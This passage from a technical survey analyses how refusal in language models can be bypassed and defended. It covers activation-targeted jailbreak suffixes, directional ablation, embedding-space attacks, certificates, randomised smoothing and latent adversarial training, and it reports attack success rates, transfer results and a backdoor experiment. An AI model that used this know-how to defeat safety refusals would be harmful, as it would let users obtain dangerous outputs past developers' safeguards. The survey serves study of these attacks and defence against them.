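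There are several possible reasons. Even without an attack, 39% of replies contained no listed refusal phrase, although both classifiers judged all of them safe. Llama 2 evidently often refuses in words that aren't on the list, so some of the 91% may be refusals too. Other replies may be irrelevant or garbled, because a string of odd tokens changes much more about the activations than their projection onto the refusal direction. Refusal may also return while the model is writing, because the search lowers the projection only for tokens in the prompt, while ablation keeps it at zero for every token of the reply.

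Cakar and colleagues conclude that suppressing refusal everywhere is more effective than suppressing it in one place, which suggests that the model represents refusal across many layers and tokens. Their results support this only when success is measured by the absence of refusal phrases. By the HarmBench classifier, the narrowest search succeeded slightly more often than the broadest (4% against 1%). Cakar and colleagues also acknowledge that a broader target may simply give the search a more useful gradient. All versions of the search used a direction from a single layer, and that direction may fit other layers less well.

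The low harmfulness scores don't show what a more persistent attacker could achieve, because Cakar and colleagues' searches were probably too short to test how well either kind of target can work. Ordinary GCG produced no harmful answers in their experiments, but in Arditi and colleagues' comparison it succeeded on the same model about a third of the time when optimised for each request, and 20.0% of the time with a general version.

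Akar found a similar gap on Gemma-2-2B with a different target. He first changed the activations of the formatting tokens between the request and the reply by adding a vector that points away from refusal. He then searched for a suffix that would produce the same activations without the vector. He compared this search with ordinary GCG and with an earlier method that targets only the angle between the activations and the steering direction. The table shows results for 22 harmful requests, in percent.

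| Attack | No refusal phrase | Harmful (HarmBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix for an agreeing opening phrase | 36.4 | 13.6 |
| Suffix matching the angle at one token | 100.0 | 4.5 |
| Suffix matching the angle at several tokens | 100.0 | 22.7 |
| Suffix matching the full activations | 90.9 | 27.3 |
| Vector added directly, no suffix | 81.8 | 50.0 |

Matching only the angle at one token removed every refusal phrase but produced only one harmful answer across 22 requests. Adding the vector directly produced harmful answers only half the time, so the suffix was imitating an imperfect attack. Coalson and Hong ablated the refusal direction throughout the prompt and reply on the same model, and 91% of answers were harmful. This difference fits the idea that refusal can return after the prompt ends, although they also used different requests and a different kind of edit.

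Text suffixes came closer to matching an added vector when Akar tried to make the model answer in German. Adding a vector for German worked on 90% of 30 prompts, and suffixes that imitated the vector worked on 86.7%. The reply only had to be in German, whereas a harmful answer also has to address the request.

Targeting activations wasn't consistently better than targeting an opening phrase. On Qwen3-1.7B, targeting the opening phrase led to harmful answers for 50% of requests and targeting activations did so for 40.9%, a difference of two requests.

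Suffixes optimised this way also seem of little use to an attacker without access to the model. Akar optimised one for Gemma-2-2B on 22 requests, and it produced harmful answers to 31.8% of new requests on that model. The same suffix produced no harmful answers on the larger Gemma-2-9B, even to the original requests.

### Whether larger models spread refusal over more directions

Cakar and colleagues also attacked four sizes of Gemma 3 with a faster search. At each position in the suffix, the search assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary and gives the model a weighted average of their embeddings. It gradually sharpens these probabilities until one real token dominates, which reduces the loss from rounding vectors to tokens at the end. The search took about 2.5 minutes on Llama-2 7B, compared with 81 minutes for ordinary GCG.

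The attack succeeded against Gemma 3 models 100% of the time at 270 million parameters, 58% at 1 billion, 34% at 4 billion and 0% at 12 billion. Cakar and colleagues suggest that larger models may represent refusal in more dimensions, which would make it harder to suppress.

The experiment doesn't test that explanation. The search aimed to make the model begin with an agreeing phrase, and nobody computed a refusal direction for any of the Gemma 3 models or counted how many refusal directions they use. The judge only checked for refusal phrases, and the smallest model became incoherent under attack, so its 100% figure is weak evidence of harmful answers. Without that figure, the trend is based on only three models.

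Cakar and colleagues mention two other possible causes. The first is Gemma 3's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, roughly twice that of Llama 3. Their method adjusts a number for every token at every position, so the larger vocabulary could make Gemma 3 harder to attack than other families. But all sizes of Gemma 3 share this vocabulary, so it alone can't explain the decline from 1 to 12 billion parameters. The second is their limited search, which is a more plausible explanation because larger models may need longer searches or longer suffixes. They decided not to try these because of safety concerns and a lack of computing power.

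Results from other model families don't show robustness rising steadily with size. Arditi et al. found that GCG worked about as well on the largest Llama 2 model as on the smallest, and that deleting one direction still bypassed refusal for most requests to the largest model when it had no system prompt. He et al. found that jailbreaks affected their 7- and 13-billion-parameter models in similar ways.

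Coalson and Hong's results for Gemma 2 fit the suggestion better, but only in part. Ablating one direction succeeded 91% of the time on the 2-billion-parameter model and 60% on the 9-billion-parameter model, and GCG's success rate fell from 59.5% to 40%. But the reversed-word attack's success rate rose from 21% to 82%, and the average over all six jailbreaks was slightly higher on the larger model, so resistance to a suffix search doesn't imply resistance to other text attacks.

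A proper test would measure how many directions an attacker has to remove to stop refusals at each model size, and would run each suffix search until further searching stopped helping. Without such a test, the 0% result means only that this search failed on the 12-billion-parameter model.

### Why text can reach only some activations

A model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Each prompt produces one activation at a given layer and token. Activation space is continuous, so almost every point in it corresponds to no prompt. *GenCtrl* (2026), which applies control theory to generative models, calls this restriction the "discrete bottleneck".

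Akar saw the effect of this restriction when he replaced the tokens in his suffixes with freely optimised vectors. With the German vector at half its usual strength, the share of Gemma-2-2B's answers that were in German rose from 53% to 97%. When he rounded the optimised vectors to the nearest real tokens, none of the answers were in German.

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that if someone adds a steering vector to a model's activations, no prompt produces exactly the same activations in the unsteered model. This holds with probability 1 over the random weights from which training starts. The result covers difference-in-means vectors like those used for refusal.

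Mishra and colleagues treat the squared distance between a steered activation from one prompt and an ordinary activation from another as a function of the model's weights. If the model uses smooth functions such as GELU, a common choice in MLPs, this distance is an analytic function, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Unless an analytic function is zero everywhere, the weights that make it zero have a total probability of zero. Mishra and colleagues rule out the exception by constructing weights for which the two activations differ. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the probability that any pair matches is also zero. An earlier theorem shows that training for a finite number of steps doesn't undo this kind of result.

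Mishra and colleagues prove that even if someone chooses a steering vector to make the activations match a prompt's activations at one token, the two almost surely differ at the next token. They also tried to recover prompts from steered activations in three open models and found none that matched.

They conclude that successful steering isn't evidence that prompts can make a model behave the same way. This is a useful warning for anyone judging a closed model by experiments on activations, and it is consistent with the gap on Llama-2 7B between 62% for ablation and 1% for the broadest suffix. But their claim that no real prompt produces the steered *behaviour* is too strong, because different activations can lead to the same behaviour, as Akar's German suffixes show.

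An attacker can avoid refusal without finding text that exactly reproduces the effect of ablation. Suppose the model in the two-number example refuses whenever the projection is above 3. Ablation moves the new prompt's activation from (4, 3) to (1.12, −0.84), and there may be no text that produces exactly that point. But any text whose activation has a projection below 3 avoids the refusal. For example, an activation of (3, 1) has a projection of 2.6. A finite set of prompts can include many that meet this condition.

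Short prompts can control much of what a model writes. In *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), researchers took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia and searched for added text that would make a chosen token the model's most likely next one. Ten or fewer added tokens were enough more than 97% of the time for the token that actually came next in the passage, and at least 85% of the time for each of the 75 tokens the model already considered most likely. Producing one ordinary token is much easier than getting a full harmful answer from a safety-trained model, but these results show that a model can have many reachable outputs even if few of its activations are reachable.

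Restricting attackers to text makes attacks harder to find but does not rule them out. Ruling them out would require proving that, for every permitted prompt containing a harmful request, the model's activations stay on the refusing side of the boundary. Mishra and colleagues' theorem is not enough to prove this, because it excludes only exact matches and sets no minimum distance between the activations that text can reach and those that lead to compliance.

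## What can be proved about a safeguard built on one direction

A few lines of algebra prove exactly what a rule on a single direction guarantees at the layer where it reads the activation. It is difficult to extend that guarantee to the attacker's prompt and the model's answer.

### The margin of a linear rule

Suppose a model refuses whenever a linear score of one activation $\mathbf{a}$ is positive:

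$$s(\mathbf{a}) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a} + b > 0.$$

The vector $\mathbf{w}$ points along the refusal direction, and $b$ sets the threshold. An attacker who adds a perturbation $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ changes the score by $\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}$. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so the score changes by at most $\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert\,\lVert\boldsymbol{\delta}\rVert$. To bring it down to zero, the attacker needs

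$$\lVert\boldsymbol{\delta}\rVert \;\ge\; \frac{|\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a} + b|}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert}.$$

The right-hand side is the activation's distance to the boundary, called its *margin*. The margin is a certificate because no shorter perturbation at that layer can flip the decision, however the attacker found it. It is also the largest possible certificate, since a perturbation of exactly this length directly against $\mathbf{w}$ reaches the boundary.

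In the two-number example, the rule is to refuse when the projection is above 3, so $\mathbf{w}$ = (0.6, 0.8) and $b$ = −3. The prompt at (4, 3) has a margin of 1.8, as found earlier. Subtracting 1.8 × (0.6, 0.8) from (4, 3) gives (2.92, 1.56), which projects to exactly 3, the threshold.

Directional ablation moves the same activation by 4.8, so the certificate doesn't cover this attack. The margin also depends on the scale of the activations. If a developer multiplied every activation and the threshold by ten, the margin would grow tenfold, but the model would be no safer. A margin is informative only when compared with an estimate of how far the attacker can move the activation.

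### From the activation back to the text

An attacker who can change only the text moves the activation indirectly, by changing embeddings that pass through the layers below the safeguard. A function has a *Lipschitz bound* of $K$ if its outputs for any two inputs are at most $K$ times as far apart as the inputs. If those layers together have this bound, an embedding change of length $\eta$ moves the activation by at most $K\eta$, so the decision cannot change as long as $\eta$ is smaller than the margin divided by $K$.

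With an invented margin of 4 and layers that stretch distances by up to a factor of $K = 50$, the certificate covers embedding changes shorter than 4/50 = 0.08. If the embeddings of two similar tokens are 1 apart, also an invented figure, swapping one for the other is a change more than 12 times too large. The swap may well leave the decision unchanged, but the certificate can't guarantee it. Twenty such swaps would move the prompt's embeddings by √20, or about 4.5. Certifying that would require a $K$ below 0.9, so the layers would have to shrink distances.

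Real transformers are harder to bound than this example. Standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, and *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) notes that computing a network's exact constant is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every network. Researchers therefore modify the architecture and compute upper bounds instead.

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) enforced a Lipschitz bound by capping the weight matrices throughout training. Their 145-million-parameter model with a bound below 10 predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to 10<sup>264</sup>. With a margin of 4, that bound would certify embedding changes of up to 4 × 10<sup>−264</sup>.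 The comparison is rough because their bound covers the whole model, from input to output, and uses a rescaled measure of length, but changing the units would not make the certificate useful.

The bound is probably far too pessimistic, because Newhouse and colleagues multiply and add the worst cases of all the components, and real text seems to come nowhere near that combination. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest entry in any activation was 160 in the model with the 10<sup>264</sup> bound and 148,480 in the ordinary model. The same team achieved a small bound in a simpler network, an image classifier. With a bound of 15.2, it was as accurate as one with a bound of 7,618.8, and it held up better when they attacked the images. For language models, there is still no proof that typical behaviour continues to hold when someone searches for an exception.

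Certificates for random changes are easier to get than certificates for changes an attacker chooses. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) bound how far typos and formatting changes can shift a model's outputs, at a confidence level the user chooses. At 99% confidence, up to one random change in a hundred may exceed the bound, and an attacker who tries hundreds of changes is looking for the ones that do. They also found that the average of a feature over many random changes often differs from its value on the original prompt. A margin measured on the original prompt can therefore overstate how safe the prompt is, even without an attacker.

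### Why no certificate covers embeddings of any size

An attacker who can set the input embeddings freely can defeat any safeguard built on one direction in most current transformers. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that these models are surjective, meaning that for any activations, there are input embeddings that produce them.

Their proof uses a common design in which each step of a layer normalises its input before processing it and then adds the result to the residual stream. The step computes

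$$g(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x} + f(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{x})),$$

where LN is the normalisation and $f$ is attention or an MLP. Normalised vectors have a limited length, so the added part has a limited length too, say at most $M$. To reach a target $\mathbf{y}$, the attacker needs an $\mathbf{x}$ equal to $\mathbf{y} - f(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{x}))$. The right-hand side always lies within $M$ of $\mathbf{y}$, so it maps a large enough ball into itself, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous map of this kind leaves some point where it is. That point is the required input. Stacking steps preserves the property.

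The argument holds for any weights, so safety training can't remove the vulnerability. It also holds when the embeddings of the harmful request stay fixed and the attacker controls only the vectors after it, because later tokens can't change earlier ones. The attacker can still choose added vectors that put any activation a rule uses at the last token on the compliant side.

Jiang and Haghtalab used this result to make GPT-2 output a 37-word sentence from a newspaper article published years after its training. They had to know the sentence in advance, so the theorem implies little about extracting unknown information. The theorem rules out a certificate with no size limit against an embedding-space attacker, but it doesn't show that the right embeddings are easy to find. It also doesn't carry over to text, where Mishra and colleagues' theorem supports the opposite conclusion.

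### What the rule leaves free

Even a perfect guarantee about the score at one layer covers only one number. In a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, an attacker can move the activation any distance along the other 4,095 dimensions without changing that score. In the two-number example, moving (4, 3) by 10 along (0.8, −0.6) gives (12, −3), which still projects to 4.8.

The layers after the safeguard use the whole activation. Suppose they produce a refusal only when the projection is above 3 and the second entry is positive. The original prompt then gets a refusal and the moved one gets an answer, although both have the same certified score. Certifying the model's behaviour would also require a proof that every activation with a high enough score leads to a refusal, whatever its values in the free dimensions.

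This gap disappears if the projection alone determines whether the answer is blocked. A developer can run a separate program that blocks the answer whenever the projection exceeds a threshold, whatever the later layers would have written. The margin then certifies the block. But such a program only helps where the developer runs the model, and it only blocks harmful requests whose projection is above the threshold.

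### What more directions add

Suppose a model has $k$ linear rules instead of one and refuses if *any* of them fires. The attacker then has to push all $k$ scores below their thresholds at once. If the directions are at right angles and each margin is $m$, the shortest perturbation that does this has length

$$\sqrt{m^2 + m^2 + \dots + m^2} = m\sqrt{k}.$$

If the model refuses when any rule fires, four orthogonal directions with equal margins double the length of the change an attacker must make, and sixteen quadruple it. Overlap between directions reduces this gain. For two directions with cosine $\rho$, the required length is $m\sqrt{2/(1+\rho)}$, where $m$ is the length required for one direction. This is 1.41$m$ at right angles, 1.15$m$ at a cosine of 0.5 and $m$ when the directions coincide. If the model refuses only when *every* rule fires, the attacker needs to defeat just the weakest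 rule, so adding directions never increases the required length and can reduce it.

These gains apply only to an attacker who is limited in how large a change they can make, not to one who deletes several directions at once, as Piras and colleagues did. Even five rules leave 4,091 of 4,096 dimensions free. Redundancy also fails if all the rules feed one shared step in the later layers that writes the refusal, because the attacker can disable that step instead. Coalson and Hong try to avoid this by training a model to refuse by other routes after one has been deleted, but they offer experimental evidence, not a proof.

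### What erasing a concept guarantees

A theorem about deleting a direction covers what linear classifiers can predict from a model's activations, but not how the model will behave. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that activations are useless to a linear classifier for predicting a label, such as harmful or harmless, if and only if every class has the same mean activation. In that case, no linear predictor can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess under any convex loss, including the usual training losses.

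If the classes share a mean, no linear predictor can have a lower average loss than the best constant guess when the loss is convex. By Jensen's inequality, a linear predictor's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class's mean. The predictor gives the same output at the shared mean for every class, so always guessing that output does at least as well. Conversely, if a constant guess is optimal for cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the predictor's weights must be zero at that guess, which forces the class means to be equal.

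Ablating the difference-in-means direction meets this condition. In the two-number example, the harmful mean (5, 5) and the harmless mean (2, 1) both become (0.8, −0.6). Removing one direction is enough to erase all the linear information about any two-valued label, however many mechanisms the model has. A successful one-direction erasure is therefore not evidence of how many directions refusal uses.

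In the same example, a non-linear classifier can still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones after ablation. Each prompt keeps only its coordinate along (0.8, −0.6), which puts the harmful prompts at −0.4 and 2.4 and the harmless ones at 0.2 and 1.8. Both pairs average 1, so a linear classifier has no difference in means to use. But the harmful prompts lie 1.4 from the average and the harmless ones 0.8, so a classifier that measures this distance separates them perfectly. An MLP can compute such a distance, so the layers after an ablation may still be able to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

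Many edits satisfy the theorem, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least:

$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - W^{+}PW(\mathbf{a} - \bar{\mathbf{a}}).$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ is the mean activation, and $W$ rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions. $P$ keeps only the part that varies with the label, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 parts of speech from the language model BERT. An older method removed 360, and classifiers still scored above the baseline.

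Each erasure covers one layer, and a later layer could turn leftover non-linear information back into a linear signal. Belrose and colleagues therefore fit a new eraser at every layer, using activations already edited at earlier layers. Arditi and colleagues deleted one fixed direction everywhere, which the theorem covers only where the class means in the edited model differ along that direction alone. Erasing part-of-speech information layer by layer from LLaMA 7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. The model could not compensate by using whatever non-linear traces remained.

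The guarantee also holds only on the data used to fit the eraser. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) found a further gap in image models when they used LEACE to hide whether a chest X-ray showed a chest tube. The tube was hard to detect overall but remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. They prove that if the hidden label is statistically associated with a useful one, no edit can linearly erase the hidden label both overall and within each group while keeping a linear signal for the useful label. Harmfulness and topic are surely associated in the prompts used to find refusal directions. Harm could therefore stay linearly readable among, say, chemistry questions after an ablation that hides it overall, though none of these experiments tested that.

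In preliminary experiments by Marshall and colleagues, LEACE controlled refusals no better than their simpler edit, and often worse. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can make a concept undetectable by every non-linear method without destroying other information, unless they know in detail how the data arose. This uncertainty affects both attackers and defenders, because there is no proof that a model will comply after an attacker deletes a direction, or that it can't use a dangerous concept after a developer erases it.

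### The defence trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove an impossibility result that seems to rule out much more. They consider a wrapper $D$ that rewrites each prompt before the model sees it. A function $f$ scores how unsafe the model's response to a prompt would be, and prompts scoring below a threshold $\tau$ are safe. They show that $D$ can't have all three of these properties:

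- *continuity*: similar prompts get similar rewrites;
- *utility preservation*: safe prompts pass through unchanged;
- *completeness*: every rewritten prompt scores below $\tau$.

The proof also assumes that $f$ is continuous, that both safe and unsafe prompts exist, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning that it isn't split into separate pieces. For example, suppose the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, with $f(x) = x$ and $\tau$ = 0.5. The wrapper leaves every number below 0.5 unchanged. Because it is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, so its output there is not below the threshold. In general, the set of points that a continuous map leaves unchanged contains its limit points, and in a connected space the safe region always has a limit point outside it.

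Bhatt and colleagues checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. The result applies only to wrappers that meet its assumptions, and it fails if any one of them is dropped. A wrapper whose output may jump can send everything from 0.5 upwards to 0, and blocklists and yes-or-no classifiers jump in this way. A wrapper that may change safe prompts can replace every prompt with the same harmless one. Less extreme wrappers of this kind cause some over-refusal.

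Connectedness is the hardest assumption to defend for text because prompts are separate strings with nothing between them. Bhatt and colleagues respond by drawing a continuous surface through the scores of real prompts, but the point that the wrapper fails to fix may then lie between prompts, so nobody could enter it. They also prove a much weaker result for finite sets, that a complete wrapper that preserves safe prompts must send two different prompts to the same place. Replacing every harmful request with one fixed harmless prompt meets this condition without depriving users of anything they were meant to have.

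The basic theorem also guarantees only that some prompt scores exactly $\tau$. If a response at the threshold is a vague or partial refusal, the failure is harmless. Proving that a region of prompts stays clearly unsafe requires an extra condition, roughly that harm rises faster near the boundary than the wrapper can reduce it.

Bhatt and colleagues tested this stronger claim on GPT-3.5 Turbo, using a grid of prompts that varied in how indirect they were and how much authority they invoked. They built a smooth wrapper that moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction in which harm falls. The theory predicted that three cells of the grid would stay unsafe, and they did, along with 65 others. But because this wrapper was designed to reduce harm so little, the result is a poor test of what a good wrapper could do. With discontinuous wrappers, the number of unsafe cells fell from 55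 to 0 as the researchers let the wrappers move prompts further.

The theorem of Bhatt and colleagues applies to wrappers, not to refusal inside a model. They exclude safety training, which changes $f$ itself so that the model responds safely to the same prompt. The theorem comes closer to applying to a safeguard that edits activations at one layer, because activation space is connected and such edits are often continuous. Suppose that a harmfulness reading is safe only if it is below 5. A continuous edit that leaves every safe reading unchanged must also leave 5 unchanged, even though 5 is unsafe. But if real text only gives readings below 4 or above 6, the edit can lower every reading above 4 to 4. This edit is continuous, makes every reading safe, and changes no reading that a safe prompt produces.

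The many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones suggest that such a gap is narrow or absent, though this is an empirical question. If so, the theorem's practical lesson for refusal is only that a continuous safeguard will have borderline cases, and that its developer has to choose between answering some slightly harmful requests and refusing some harmless ones.

### Voting over altered copies of a prompt

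Randomised smoothing gives certificates for text without needing a Lipschitz bound. The defender makes many randomly altered copies of a prompt, runs the model on each and takes a majority vote. An attack that depends on a few exact tokens will be missing from many of the copies.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide most of the user's tokens in each copy and keep the system prompt and formatting intact. Their attacker knows the whole model but can replace only $R$ of the user's $N$ tokens. If each copy keeps $k$ tokens, the probability that it contains none of the replaced ones is

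$$P_0 = \binom{N-R}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}.$$

Copies without replaced tokens are the same before and after the attack, so the attack can change at most a share $1 - P_0$ of the votes. If a share $p$ of copies originally led to refusal, refusal still has a majority after the attack whenever $p - (1 - P_0) > 1/2$.

Cheng and colleagues print a weaker condition, which amounts to $p > 1 - P_0$ and is not enough to guarantee the decision. Suppose there are three tokens, each copy shows one of them, and two of the three lead to refusal. Then $p = 2/3$, and $P_0 = 2/3$ for one replaced token, so their condition certifies the decision. But an attacker who replaces one of those two tokens can reduce the refusal share to 1/3 and win the vote.

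The corrected condition certifies only small changes to a request. For a 20-token request with 5 tokens visible in each copy, certifying against one replaced token requires $p$ above 0.75, and certifying against two requires $p$ above 0.947. Three replaced tokens can't be certified at any $p$. The certificate can never cover replacement of half or more of the tokens, because $P_0$ would then be at most 1/2 even if each copy showed only one token. It therefore can't cover a 20-token adversarial suffix on a 20-token request, or any jailbreak that rewrites most of the request.

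Smoothing may still work much better than can be proved. Cheng and colleagues also trained Llama 3 to recognise requests from fragments. They report that the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, and that the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for smoothing with altered characters. These results were measured under particular attacks and don't follow from the certificate.

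The earlier method SmoothLLM alters characters in copies of a prompt, and its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least a given number of characters are changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this rarely holds. The success of GCG and PAIR prompts declined gradually as more characters were altered instead of dropping to zero, so the paper assumes only that the attack fails with a certain probability. An attack that survives in each copy independently with 20% probability wins a majority of ten copies 0.6% of the time, but one that survives with 50% probability wins 38% of the time. The certificate therefore depends on an accurate estimate of the survival rate, and an attacker who knows about the defence can optimise the attack to raise that rate. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) extends the theory to smoothing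 defences in general and reports that its own version also works against adaptive attacks.

Someone running an open-weight model can skip the vote. These defences also certify only that the decision stays the same, so if a model would have answered a harmful request anyway, they can certify its decision to answer.

### A bound for continuous adversarial training

Continuous adversarial training teaches a model to refuse while an adversary perturbs its embeddings. Most attackers type text instead, so it is not obvious why this should help. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) proves a bound that offers an explanation in a much simpler setting.

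Their model is a single attention layer without the usual softmax, and it does linear regression. Its prompt contains $N$ solved examples, each a vector with its correct number, followed by a new vector whose number it must predict. The attacker changes the vectors of the last $M$ examples by up to $\rho$ each, in imitation of an adversarial suffix. During training, the adversary instead perturbs the examples' embeddings by up to $\varepsilon$. Fu and Wang show that the trained model's expected error under attack is at most of the order of

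$$\frac{\left(1 + M\rho^2/N^2\right)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \varepsilon^4} + \text{a constant},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches different directions. The bound falls as $\varepsilon$ grows, so practice against perturbed embeddings provably helps against perturbed inputs. If all the singular values are 1, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 2 divides the first term by 17.

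This bound limits average error and is not a certificate for any particular prompt. It never falls below the constant, and it applies to a model trained on a simplified loss that is never smaller than the real one. The singular values also come from training, so they may change with $\varepsilon$. The setting has no refusals, harmful requests or chain of non-linear layers.

Fu and Wang then trained six chat models and attacked each with 100 harmful requests. They compared ordinary continuous adversarial training with a version that adds a penalty, based on the bound, for unequal singular values. The table shows, in percent, GCG's success rate and how often a judge preferred the model's answers to harmless questions over an older model's.

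| Model | GCG: original | GCG: adversarial training | GCG: with penalty | Preferred: original | Preferred: adversarial training | Preferred: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 | 12.6 | 16.4 | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 | 23.6 | 15.6 | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 |
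| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 | 20.6 | 16.8 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8 | 18.0 | 16.0 | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 |

Training on perturbed embeddings clearly made the suffix attack less successful on all six models, but it also worsened their ordinary answers, drastically in Mistral's case. The penalty helped Vicuna keep much more of its answer quality but lowered Llama-3.1's considerably.

The experiments are better evidence that the method works than that the theory behind its penalty is right. Fu and Wang gave the adversarial part of the loss a weight of 0.5 in the ordinary version and 0.1 in their own, so Vicuna's better answers may be due to weaker adversarial training. Changing the strength of the penalty fivefold had no consistent effect on two models. They also trained with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05. Its fourth power, which is what appears in the formula, is about 0.000006 and would hardly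 matter unless the smallest singular value were about as small.

### Which guarantees are possible

| What the attacker changes | Is a guarantee possible? |
|---|---|
| The activation a linear rule reads, by less than its margin | Yes, for the rule's decision but not for what later layers do |
| Embeddings, by a small amount | Yes, but known bounds are far too loose to cover a token swap in a capable model |
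| Fewer than half of the user's tokens | Sometimes, by smoothing, if the vote is clear enough |
| Embeddings, by any amount | No, in transformers that normalise before each step |
| The weights, or the safeguard itself | No, because the attacker can remove the rule |
| The wording, without restriction | Not ruled out, but nobody has a proof |

The last row matters most for a model served to the public. There are about 10<sup>94</sup> possible 20-token suffixes from a vocabulary of 50,000, so a developer can't check them one by one. A proof would also need a formal definition of a harmful request that includes every paraphrase. A linear rule on activations can't supply that definition, because the rule depends on the model having already detected the harm.

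## Training models under perturbed activations

A developer can train a model against attacks and measure how well it resists them, although no proof covers every wording of a harmful request. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model throughout training and trains it to behave well under each attack. This is slow with text attacks, because each one needs a long search over tokens. *Latent adversarial training* (LAT) instead adds a vector to the model's activations, and a few gradient steps can find a damaging vector.

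In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) perturb a model's activations during training to protect it against failures that developers haven't foreseen. They say they are not concerned with attackers who add vectors to activations, which most attackers can't do. Nobody can list every prompt that makes a model misbehave, but different prompts may lead to similar activations in the middle layers, where the model represents text more abstractly. Perturbing those activations may therefore produce a failure before anyone has found a prompt for it. The drawback is that some of the training uses activations that no prompt can produce.

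### How a round of training works

LAT divides the model at one layer. Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the activations that the layers up to that point compute from a prompt $x$, and let $g_\theta$ be the rest of the model, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model is likely to give the desired reply $y$, which for a harmful request is a refusal. Casper and colleagues train the model to solve

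$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert\boldsymbol{\delta}_i\rVert \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\boldsymbol{\delta}_i),\, y_i\big).$$

An automated adversary performs the inner maximisation. With the weights fixed, it moves the perturbation $\boldsymbol{\delta}_i$ step by step in a direction that raises the loss, shortening it whenever its length exceeds $\varepsilon$. The outer step then holds the perturbation fixed and updates the weights so that the model refuses despite it. The adversary then starts again, because a perturbation that worked on the old weights may fail on the new ones.

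A model could pass this test by refusing everything. To prevent that, developers usually add a loss on harmless requests that rewards the model either for answering well or for keeping its predictions close to those it made before the training.

In the two-number example, the model refuses when the projection is above 3, and the harmful prompt at (4, 3) projects to 4.8. An adversary with a limit of 2 can push this projection down to 2.8 and get an answer. Lowering the threshold to 2.7 prevents this, and the two harmless prompts, at 1.4 and 2.6, still get answers. But an adversary with a limit of 3 can push the harmful prompt's projection down to 1.8. A threshold low enough to stop this would make the model refuse the harmless prompt at 2.6, unless training also changed the earlier layers so that harmful and harmless prompts lay further apart. Training with a larger $\varepsilon$ therefore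 tends to make the model more robust but also more likely to refuse harmless prompts.

LAT is in effect an attempt to widen the margin around each training prompt. It doesn't certify that margin, because the adversary searches only briefly and may miss a perturbation that works.

### What the adversary aims for

Casper and colleagues use an *untargeted* adversary, which makes the desired reply less likely without aiming for a particular bad one. They compared LAT with adversarial training on inputs, which for text meant perturbing embeddings. In image classification, LAT improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under unfamiliar attacks 68% more than input-level training did, but in text classification it did so by only about 1% more.

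They also planted backdoors (hidden triggers that set off a chosen response) in Llama 2 7B and tried to train them away without using the triggers. LAT did better than embedding-level training on one dataset and worse on another, and some runs of both methods entrenched the backdoors. The experiments did not include jailbreaks, so the results are weak evidence that untargeted LAT protects refusal.

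Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, introduced a *targeted* version for language models. Each training example has a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful reply $\tilde{y}$, and the adversary tries to make the model give the harmful reply. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) writes this as a single contest:

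$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\boldsymbol{\delta}\rVert \le \varepsilon} \Big[\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\boldsymbol{\delta}),\, y\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\boldsymbol{\delta}),\, \tilde{y}\big)\Big].$$

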